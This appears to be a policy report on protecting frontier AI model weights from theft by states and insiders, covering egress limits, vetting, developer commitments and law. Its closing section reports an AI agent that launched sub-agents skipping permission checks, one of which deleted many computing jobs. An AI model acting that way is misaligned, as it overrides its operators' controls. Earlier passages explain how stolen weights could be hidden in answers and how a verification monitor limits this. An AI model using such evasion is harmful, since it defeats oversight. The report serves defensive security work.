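Legitimate work has to fit through the same connection. At 100 kilobits per second, about one gigabyte can leave in a day, or roughly 2,000 English words every second. That is probably enough for a research staff that mainly needs text. To save capacity, the draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or having it send out only the outline of an experiment for weaker models to carry out. This approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. If they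 aren't, the developer needs other controls.

A limit this low would not work for a public service. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes flow in and out of their data centres every day. If one terabyte of answers leaves each day, an attacker who could replace all of them with pieces of the model could steal our two-terabyte file in two days. The SL5 network avoids this problem because it has no publicly accessible systems. A developer that sells access to a model has to run it outside that network, with a much higher limit or none.

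### Detecting weights hidden in answers

An attacker who controls the server could disguise the stolen data as normal text. A simple filter can find long rows of numbers, but the attacker could instead choose between plausible words according to a secret code. The proposed defence relies on the fact that anyone with the weights, the user's question and the right random seed can largely predict the answer.

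A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The server then picks one with the help of a random number. These numbers come from a starting value, the seed, and using the same seed again should produce the same choices. The defence has three steps:

- The system that passes answers to users records each question, answer and seed, along with the versions of the model and the code.
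- A separate verification server takes a random sample of these records and uses a trusted copy of the model to check each token.
- The security team investigates when an answer contains too many tokens that the model would have been very unlikely to choose.

Checking an answer takes less chip time than generating it, because the verification server can process a finished answer in a single pass. With short texts, chips can check about three to five times as much as they could generate in the same time.

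The verifier cannot require an exact match, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. In the experiments, rounding could change the choice of token at about 2% of positions. These are the positions where an attacker can hide data. If the verifier would accept any of *k* tokens at a position, the choice between them can carry at most log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits, which is one bit for two tokens and zero for one. If 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, an answer can hide an average of 0.02 bits per token. Without any check, an attacker with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens could hide 17 bits per token.

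The tests used four open models with roughly 3 to 30 billion parameters, which generated answers of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts from a public collection of conversations. The first scoring method gave the worst possible score to about 0.1% of honest tokens from the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the researchers added a second check on whether a token was among the model's most likely candidates. With both checks, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of this model's output capacity for hidden data. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days, compared with about one day without the defence.

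The rate of false alarms is unclear. The paper's abstract gives a rate below 1 in 100, while its list of contributions gives 1 in 10,000. A million honest tokens would trigger up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second, and a public service produces far more than a million tokens a day. The paper leaves each company to decide how to combine the scores into a warning that staff can act on.

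The figure of 200 days also assumes that nobody has tampered with the verification server or the records, that the attacker cannot predict which answers the server will check, and that the weights cannot leave by any other route. A state would probably attack these weak points first. An attacker might also speed up the theft by finding prompts that offer more choices for hiding data. But the calculation assumes that the attacker uses every available choice perfectly, so a real theft would probably be slower.

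The method is at an early stage. The largest model tested is far smaller than our hypothetical trillion-parameter model, and the tests did not include speculative decoding, a common technique for generating text faster. The authors, one of whom works at Anthropic, present the method mainly as a way to move from SL3 to SL4 and as a basis for SL5. The method does not prevent distillation, because a distiller learns from honest answers.

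### What the developer would give up

The most obvious drawback is slower research. Staff would have to test and sign code before it could run near the weights. They could not take phones into the secure rooms, and visitors and most employees would need a constant escort. Thiergart and colleagues say they want to keep the pace of innovation high, but they do not estimate how much time researchers would lose or how much the measures would cost. A developer therefore can't yet judge from the draft whether the protection is worth the delay and expense.

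Limiting how fast data can leave a site might make it impossible to train a model across several sites. The chips have to exchange results regularly, and these exchanges are often too large for a limited connection. The draft mentions sending drives between sites once a day as a speculative solution for one type of training. Otherwise, the developer would need enough chips and electricity at a single site. Relaxing the limit would make training easier but would also let an attacker copy the weights faster, so the task force is asking for other ideas.

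Developers may also need government help. A private company cannot vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can, and the draft leaves open whether private vetting would ever be sufficient for SL5. Companies without government contracts have no access to the strongest certified encryption devices or to the US programme for trusted chip factories. Smaller open questions include how to screen foreign employees to an equivalent standard and how separate power and cooling systems must be.

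### The proposal for a national sprint

Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the US government should lead this work. He proposes a two- to three-year programme under the White House, involving the defence and energy departments, the intelligence agencies and others. It would cover hardware, software, personnel, buildings and joint security operations.

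Nevo expects companies to invest too little in security on their own, because a company bears only part of the damage if a state compromises its models, and it falls behind if it pays for security while its competitors do not. The gap between the company's losses and the total damage is widest for sabotage. If a foreign state plants a backdoor to use in a future war, the company's profits do not suffer in peacetime. But theft hurts the company directly, and Nevo accepts that companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property.

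Other specialists also want the state involved. In the survey by Gekker and colleagues, a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first in importance, and public-private partnerships came sixth. Nevo is a senior author of that paper too, so its support is not fully independent.

The programme would pay for new security technology and give companies access to some government technology. Every three months, US intelligence and military hackers would use undisclosed software flaws, break-ins and insiders' credentials to attack important AI systems. These exercises would test defences in ways that commercial teams cannot.

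The most expensive part is a set of highly secure data centres. Nevo wants to begin with small pilot facilities that can run finished models but not train new ones from scratch. Full SL5 facilities would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it does its national laboratories. He recommends developing the tools now and deciding later when to use them, and argues that preparation by itself does not slow down AI. Research would suffer when a developer moved its work into such a facility.

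The pilot facilities could also house models in an emergency, if it becomes clear only after training that they need strong protection. This closely resembles the problem of transferring a dangerous model. However, a facility can protect a model only once it arrives, and by then the weights may have spent months in ordinary data centres, where a state could already have copied them.

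## How can developers guard against people who already have access?

Air gaps, shielded rooms and encrypted links keep out people without permission to enter. They do not stop insiders, who are people with legitimate access who misuse it or act under coercion or deception. The login system accepts an insider's password, the storage system decrypts the files, and the activity looks like normal work in the logs. Insiders may also know what the security team watches for.

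Insider theft can go on for months, as a case at Google shows. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that US prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, who developed software for the company's AI data centres, of uploading more than 500 confidential files over about a year while secretly working for two start-ups in China. He allegedly pasted material into a notes app and converted it to PDFs to avoid detection. Google learned of some of the uploads in December 2023. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

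### Malicious, recruited, coerced and careless insiders

A malicious insider acts from greed, ambition or anger. INSA, a US association for the intelligence and national security community, distinguishes angry employees from dismissed ones. A manager may still be able to settle an angry employee's grievance, but after a dismissal the company has to end access promptly and monitor more closely for a time.

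A recruited insider works for someone else, often for money. In *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, the US Department of Justice accused two Twitter employees of giving Saudi officials private information about users, including dissidents. A jury found Abouammo guilty in 2022. The other employee left the country before prosecutors could charge him, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. Insiders can also be recruited before they are hired. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a stock market filing in which Anthropic reports that people have applied for jobs there under false identities.

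The same filing warns that states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. A state might, for example, threaten relatives who live under its control. Vetting can do little about this because a coerced insider may have been honest when hired and passed every check. The company therefore needs a way for employees to report such pressure without automatically losing their jobs.

Careless insiders mean no harm but make it easier for others to gain access. They may reuse a password, leave a spare copy on an unprotected server, or approve a colleague's request without reading it. INSA recommends training them and monitoring their email and downloads more closely.

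Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned or compromised AI model as an insider threat, though their draft has no measures specific to it.

### Limiting what one person can do

The simplest control is to give fewer people access. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who can reach the weights has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning against the company in a given year. The chance that at least one person does is about 63% if 1,000 people have access, and about 5% if 50 do.

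Those who remain need access only for particular tasks. An engineer who must repair a storage server on Tuesday can receive permission for that server until Tuesday evening. Someone who steals the engineer's password on Wednesday can't use it to reach anything important. However, this system creates a steady stream of requests, and busy approvers may start to grant them without checking them carefully.

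Dual authorisation requires two people to approve a sensitive action. In the example of 50 people, the chance that two or more turn against the developer in the same year is about 0.12%, if each decides independently. The real risk is higher because one insider can recruit another, and a state that approaches one employee may approach several. The NIST catalogue, on which the SL5 draft builds, therefore advises organisations to consider rotating the approvers, so that an insider cannot count on a particular partner. It also warns that waiting for a second approval can be dangerous in an emergency. A developer can reduce this problem by letting one person cut off a suspect's access but requiring two to restore it.

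Requiring two approvals achieves little if one person controls everything else. Under separation of duties, the person who requests a copy cannot approve it, the storage administrator does not hold the encryption keys, and neither can edit the logs. Small teams find this difficult because the same few experts often build, run and repair a system.

Monitoring has to find misuse that these rules allow. The SL5 draft calls for a programme that brings together staff from information security, personnel security, legal, human resources and physical security. According to the NIST text, some insider crimes follow visible trouble at work, such as conflicts with colleagues. But the evidence for particular warning signs is thin. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, is building its own framework from real cases. It says existing frameworks leave out psychological and social factors, cover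 only computer activity, or rely on minimal or poor data.

Even a fairly accurate system for detecting malicious insiders can raise too many false alarms. If a company of 2,000 people had two malicious insiders, and its system flagged both of them along with 5% of everyone else, the security team would have to investigate about 100 innocent employees.

Employees should lose access when they leave, but they will still know what they learned on the job. Developers can use contracts to restrict what former staff do next and require them to keep secrets. A court can enforce such a contract only against someone within its reach, and the second Twitter suspect shows how easily a person can get beyond it.

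### An engineer asks to copy a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a version of the model that the developer saves during training. Suppose an engineer wants to copy one to a different group of servers for an overnight test. This hypothetical procedure combines the SL5 draft's rules with ordinary security practice:

1. The engineer submits a request that names the checkpoint, the destination, the purpose and the time at which access should end. The system rejects the request if such tests are not part of her job.
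2. The head of the testing team confirms that the test is real and cannot run where the checkpoint already is.
3. A weight custodian, whom the system picks from a rota, confirms that the destination is as well protected as the source. (The draft uses "custodian" for an individual employee with the highest clearance, not for the organisation that has custody.)
4. The team head and the custodian each release half of the key that unlocks the copy. Neither half works alone.
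5. An automated service copies the encrypted file to the destination and adds it to the register of copies. The engineer can run the test but never holds the file or the key.
6. Security staff who cannot approve transfers compare the log with the request.
7. The engineer's access ends at the stated time. The service deletes the copy, and the security staff check that it has gone.

An engineer acting alone would have to deceive two people and would still not have her own copy. If she had an accomplice, the result would depend on who it was.

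If the team head helps her, they can invent a test. The custodian approves the plausible request, which creates an unnecessary copy, but that copy is still on protected servers. If the custodian helps her instead, they can use a genuine test to send the checkpoint to a less secure destination, and the team head has no reason to object to the test.

The team head and the custodian are the most dangerous pair of approvers because together they have the whole key. Even if they collude, the transfer service sends files only to listed destinations, and the egress limit slows any transfer of the weights out of the building. However, an administrator who maintains the transfer service could add a destination to the list. Separation of duties therefore has to cover the people who maintain the security tools as well as those who use them.

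An accomplice may not know about the theft. According to ABC News, prosecutors alleged that Ding had a colleague scan his Google badge three times to make it look as if he was in the building. The colleague may have thought of it as a small favour. Similarly, if an approver trusts an engineer and approves everything she sends, dual authorisation becomes a decision by one person.

### The five sensitivity levels for staff

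The SL5 draft covers sophisticated insiders, whom some developers exclude from the threats their standards address. Thiergart and colleagues assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for basic corporate access to SenL-5 for weight custodians. The level depends on how close the job brings someone to the protected models and the systems that guard them, and the developer reviews each position's level every year. Each row of the table adds to the obligations in the rows above it.

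| Level | Obligations the employee accepts | Checks the draft specifies |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring | Background disclosure form, periodic criminal record checks, account audits |
| SenL-3 | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs | Same form, closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Dual authorisation, notice of travel | Interviews with the employee and with referees |
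| SenL-5 | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving | Same interviews, intensive monitoring of work on the most sensitive systems |

Every dual authorisation involving weights must include at least one SenL-5 employee. Two authorised people must be present in the secure rooms at all times, and even SenL-4 staff need an escort there. The developer rescreens staff every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, or sooner if they move to a more sensitive job or monitoring raises a concern.

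The background form imitates the SF-86, the questionnaire for US security clearances, but the developer can check the answers only against sources open to a private company. It cannot search government intelligence files for an applicant's contacts with a foreign intelligence service. Thiergart and colleagues say their scheme is as close to government clearance as a private company can feasibly get, though it may still not be enough against a state. If it isn't, developers could seek government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

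Government vetting would not necessarily cause long delays. DCSA, the main US vetting agency, completed the fastest 90% of Top Secret investigations in an average of 57 days in early 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. In April, DCSA ended periodic reinvestigations of cleared contractors and now requires a new questionnaire every five years, according to its *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026). A developer that followed the SL5 draft would rescreen people more often, but with fewer records to consult.

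A June 2026 presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the energy department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies. It lists personnel vetting as one possible form of assistance, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, US authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, and charged him with intercepting oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the criminal complaint, which alleges that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room around 28 September. OpenAI staff found it two days later, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port. According to the complaint, he had no authority to enter the room and had used a workplace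 tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and the location of executives.

OpenAI dismissed him. It reported no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to Mint's *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*.

Prosecutors later alleged that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI project, The Straits Times reported. They also told the court that he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His lawyer denied that he planned to flee, pointing to an interview for US citizenship in November. On 19 October, Judge Alex Tse ordered him held without bail as a flight risk.

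By late November, prosecutors had told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government, and their case looked narrower. On 24 November, Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond with a GPS monitor, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer might have such material legitimately, so its presence does not prove theft. Alfozan's lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove illusory. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for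 a delay.

Even if the allegations are true, the recorder threatened OpenAI's plans and research ideas much more directly than its weights. None of the controls on copying a checkpoint would have detected it. Room access restrictions and regular searches for hidden devices are better suited to this kind of attack. An employee found the recorder. The SL5 draft's rule on reporting foreign contacts would have applied to the alleged recruitment attempts if the engineer's job had been at SenL-3 or above.

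### Complaints about broad access inside OpenAI

Some former employees were not surprised by the discovery. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in an account carried by NDTV, that staff had been warning senior leaders and the board about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

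They complained mainly that too many people could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace chat service. In 2023, an outsider broke in and took details about the GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, so if the details were there, every employee could have read them too.

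OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository does not contain the model weights. It said it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools, though three of the sources said it had not done so in the past. One source said that in August an executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure.

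Both accounts may be accurate, since they mostly concern different assets. The sources complained about code and research, while OpenAI's strongest assurance is about weights. But the sources are anonymous, and the assurance comes only from OpenAI.

Broad access also helps outsiders. The security firm Hacktron AI says three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and from there reached the main repository. An intruder who takes over an employee's account can see what the employee can see, so limiting internal access reduces the damage from both insiders and outsiders.

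### Hiring from intelligence agencies

Developers have begun to recruit former intelligence and counterintelligence officers. Constantin, summarizing a Financial Times investigation, writes that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

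The companies are also restricting access within their offices. OpenAI has installed turnstiles and closed off some areas with "tented spaces". Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Former intelligence officers know how foreign intelligence services approach employees and can train staff to recognise such approaches. Hiring them improves a company's judgement, but they cannot bring government files, so the company still lacks those records for vetting.

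### Research speed, foreign staff and whistleblowers

Many AI researchers come from universities, where people discuss their work openly, and developers keep a similar culture to attract staff and encourage new ideas. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. Defenders of stricter controls can answer that most researchers can test a model through an internal service without holding the file, and that the SL5 draft reserves its strictest rules for the weight enclaves. This answer is convincing for weights but much less convincing for research ideas, because researchers must know an idea to use it.

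Vetting by nationality would exclude much of the workforce. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the US in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. US law also generally forbids employers from discriminating by national origin. Yet export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the US as an export to that person's home country. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and also shut out its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

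Just Security recommends that developers examine people's contacts and conduct, such as regular travel to a country of concern or financial ties there, and investigate most thoroughly the few who could move weights or disable a model's safeguards. Defence companies already use similar plans. Under one part of the US arms export rules, nationality alone does not bar a person from access.

That approach is fairer and probably more accurate, since a hostile intelligence service can also recruit citizens. But the law would still require a licence for Chinese nationals to do some jobs, and under the arms export rules the government's policy is to refuse one. Developers might have to keep these employees away from certain weapons-related tests.

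Privacy law limits background checks on everyone. A Californian employer that pays an outside firm to investigate an applicant must disclose the inquiry, obtain written consent and offer a copy of the report. One specialist told the US Senate that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns. Just Security suggests leaving such information with the government, which would send the company only a recommendation. Applicants would then find it harder to challenge mistakes.

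Intensive monitoring may also discourage whistleblowers. An employee who believes a model is dangerous might collect documents, argue with managers and contact a regulator or journalist, all of which a system built to find spies could flag. The NIST text mentions patterns of disgruntled behaviour as a possible warning sign, and people who complain about safety are often disgruntled. The OpenAI staff who spoke to Reuters did so anonymously.

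INSA advises companies not to treat every disengaged employee as a threat, and NIST recommends involving lawyers because monitoring personnel records raises privacy concerns. A developer can also focus more on what people do with weights and keys than on their opinions and private conversations. It can offer a reporting channel that the insider-threat team cannot read, and promise not to punish those who use it. A sample safety framework from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists protections against retaliation. Such protections also help security, because employees who trust the company are more likely to report a colleague's odd request or a foreign recruiter's approach.

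## What security have developers promised, and what have they reached?

The large AI developers publish their own security standards, usually as part of a wider policy on catastrophic risks. These policies require a developer to guard a model's weights better once the model can do something dangerous enough. The developer itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, and mostly checks its own compliance.

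### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are separate standards that cover different attackers, despite their similar names. Claude Opus 4 was the first model released under ASL-3, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

The security half of the standard aims to make Anthropic "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights. The attackers it covers, as quoted in Habryka (2025), *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, include hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with known techniques. The standard excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state and the ability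 to build new attacks from undisclosed software flaws.

Anthropic's promise about employees covers only "basic insider risk", which it defined as the risk from someone who has no access to the systems that process weights. The promise excludes "sophisticated insiders", a category that includes anyone who has such access or can request it for a limited time.

This exclusion dates from 14 May 2025, the month Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect. Until then the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change. At this level the company mainly worried that large numbers of people would get an unguarded model that could help them make weapons, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a prompt or technique that defeats the safeguards for everyone) was more likely than theft to cause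 this. It added that few employees could steal a model anyway. Critics suspected that Anthropic had changed the wording because it could not meet the old standard. The public record neither confirms nor rules this out.

The stated reasons are only partly convincing. A jailbreak may well be more likely than theft by an employee, but an employee who steals the weights and posts them online also gives everyone a model without safeguards, and the company cannot fix that with a patch as it can a jailbreak. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop such insiders, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

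Anthropic's policy page still lists the security measures it planned for ASL-3 in October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). Staff would get temporary access to weights only after giving a reason, touching a hardware security key and getting a colleague's approval. Researchers would work with tools that never gave them the weights directly. The company also planned to put fake weights on its network. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open them, so any attempt would strongly suggest an intruder.

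### What changed in the third version

As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this commitment with two lists: what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do but does not promise to do alone.

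| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of misuse | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
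| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious research projects on security, and central logs of all critical AI development | Roughly SL4, plus controls on every insider, including the chief executive |

Anthropic would consider a model at the third threshold if it could replace the company's entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost. It would also consider the threshold reached if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further.

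SL4 appears only in the right-hand column, and it is conditional there because the recommended strength of security depends on which capable attackers remain outside a credible international safety regime. Under the recommendation, developers and states that had joined such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has or will soon have a model at the third threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all the competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until it matches them. In a third situation, which is probably the most likely, several developers are close together and some are careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, but says it would strongly consider a pause.

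Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the safeguards are adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that has a role in governing the company. At least 200 employees receive the full text. An outside review is required only when a report covers a model at the third threshold and leaves out so much that public readers cannot judge its conclusions. The trust can request a review at other times. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. About once a year, another outside party checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether the weights are safe.

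### What the other large developers promise

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two thresholds for a model's ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" ability in any of these areas could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model with "Critical" ability could open new routes. The framework required OpenAI to meet its High security standard before releasing a model with High ability. It contained no security standard for Critical ability, and required OpenAI to halt development of a model at that level until the company had written that standard.

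Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) is the easiest to compare with RAND's work because it uses the same security levels. It recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that can fully automate it. Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework, both from 2025, are less specific. All these companies revise their documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

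| Developer | What triggers stronger security | Attackers it should stop | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Help with chemical or biological weapons, or automated research | Criminals, corporate spies and untargeted state attacks, but not targeted state attacks or insiders with access to weight systems | Chief executive and one officer, with outside review in some cases |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High or Critical ability in three areas | No fixed classes, because OpenAI writes its own threat model | Internal advisory group and a board committee, with outside audits of security controls |
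| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | Those that match RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4 | Internal safety councils |
| Meta (February 2025) | High or critical contribution to a catastrophic attack | No classes named | Senior managers |
| xAI (August 2025) | No graded levels | Motivated attackers not backed by a state | Staff responsible for each risk |

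For models that could help with biological weapons, Google DeepMind recommends only SL2, which RAND designed to stop lone professionals and which does not cover insiders. Google may well protect its systems better, since it has defended a global network against states for many years, but its framework does not require it to. Meta promises to prevent theft of a critical model only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, so the cost to the business can justify weaker protection.

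None of the five developers promises SL5. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention SL4, but only as a recommendation or for a model that can do a research team's work.

OpenAI has described some of its measures to the press. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* summarises a July 2025 Financial Times report, which said the company keeps internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approves an internet connection. The company had also introduced biometric access controls and stricter entry rules at data centres. The connection rule is close to what RAND recommends at higher security levels, but its value depends on how many exceptions the company approves.

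### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. Weights count as unreleased even if customers can use the model, as long as they cannot download it. Developers must follow their framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

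California's SB 53 sets no minimum security level. Its main effect is to make companies' voluntary promises enforceable, which also gives their lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so a court would not necessarily apply the company's best-known policy. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, largely follows SB 53. Both laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

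The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. A March 2025 draft of the code set RAND's SL3, or an equivalent, as the minimum. The final version, from July 2025, drops the reference to SL3 and instead requires each signatory to set a security goal that covers insiders, outsiders not backed by a state, and any other attackers it should expect given what its models can do.

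This comes close to SL3 in substance, since RAND's third class of attackers also consists of criminal groups and insiders. But without the reference to SL3, a regulator who wants to challenge a company's measures has no agreed list to compare them with. METR has published a sample framework, drawn mainly from the code, that developers can adapt.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The code's duty to cover insiders is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which excludes the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic could resolve this in a separate document, which its policy provides for wherever the law requires more than the policy does.

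### The Financial Times assessment

In early December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL3 or just below it. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters could not verify it. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* refers to security reviews of the two companies. Neither article identifies who carried out the assessments, what the assessors could inspect or how they turned their findings into a level.

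Brianna Rosen, who once worked at the National Security Council and has studied security at Anthropic and OpenAI, said on the record that the companies were "not even fully" at SL3. RAND's levels are all-or-nothing, so by her account neither company has reached SL3. Rosen is now research director at an AI policy think tank, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. She has expertise, but she also argues for a larger government role, and a poor rating supports that argument.

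The report appeared days after the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. A joint statement with other US officials described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread. According to World Journal, a hostile state that stole the discoveries, or made them itself, could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data. Gupta adds that adversaries are already collecting encrypted material in the hope of reading it later. The mathematics behind such a discovery might fit in a short document, so to guard against this danger a company would have to protect its research as well as its weights.

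TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers an earlier outside study of the buildings, a 2025 report that had circulated in the White House. The report concluded that attackers could steal or spy on models in today's top data centres, and that the most advanced sites under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, were probably vulnerable too. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote it, warned that companies might end up with dozens of sites that nobody could refit to the necessary standard. TIME saw only a redacted version, so the public cannot check this evidence either.

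The gradings agree with each other and are consistent with Anthropic's own statements, so it is credible that the leading developers can probably stop most criminals but cannot reliably stop a capable state. The evidence does not support finer distinctions, such as whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, reports that Anthropic's protections for model weights do not cover sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of undisclosed flaws, and that Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can yet withstand them. Anthropic's admission about its own security is more credible than an assurance would be, because it gains little by exposing a weakness. Its claim about the other companies deserves more caution,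 because Anthropic cannot inspect their systems and the claim makes it look no worse than they do.

The appendix on weights lists ten controls:

- limits on how much data can leave;
- approval by two people for access to weights;
- lists of approved programs, which block all others;
- hardware security keys;
- authorisation of each device;
- restrictions on where in the cloud staff may store data;
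- a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts;
- division of the network into separate segments;
- central monitoring for unusual activity;
- rejection of sensitive operations that come from unapproved locations.

These are sensible measures, and several match RAND's list for SL3. But Anthropic redacted caveats to six of the ten and did not say which six. The strength of such measures depends on details like the rate an egress limit permits and who can bypass two-person approval. Readers of the public version therefore know what kinds of defence exist but can't tell how strong they are.

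Anthropic expects its model weights to become harder to secure for three reasons. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies in quality. Attackers are improving faster than defences. And as the company checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive relative to misusing the official service.

Developers also need to secure models they haven't released, because the weights can still be stolen. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), quotes Anthropic as saying that it trains many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release.

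In its plan for automated research, Anthropic aims for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. In August it was still far from this. One monitor covered 25% of the most consequential actions that common coding agents took, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model used tools. At the 0.2% rate, if an agent took 100 harmful actions and each was sampled independently, there would be about an 82% chance that the monitor covered none of them.

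In one case of such a gap, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were missing, but an agent that quietly copied something would not have left that sign. Anthropic believes the agent that deleted them meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

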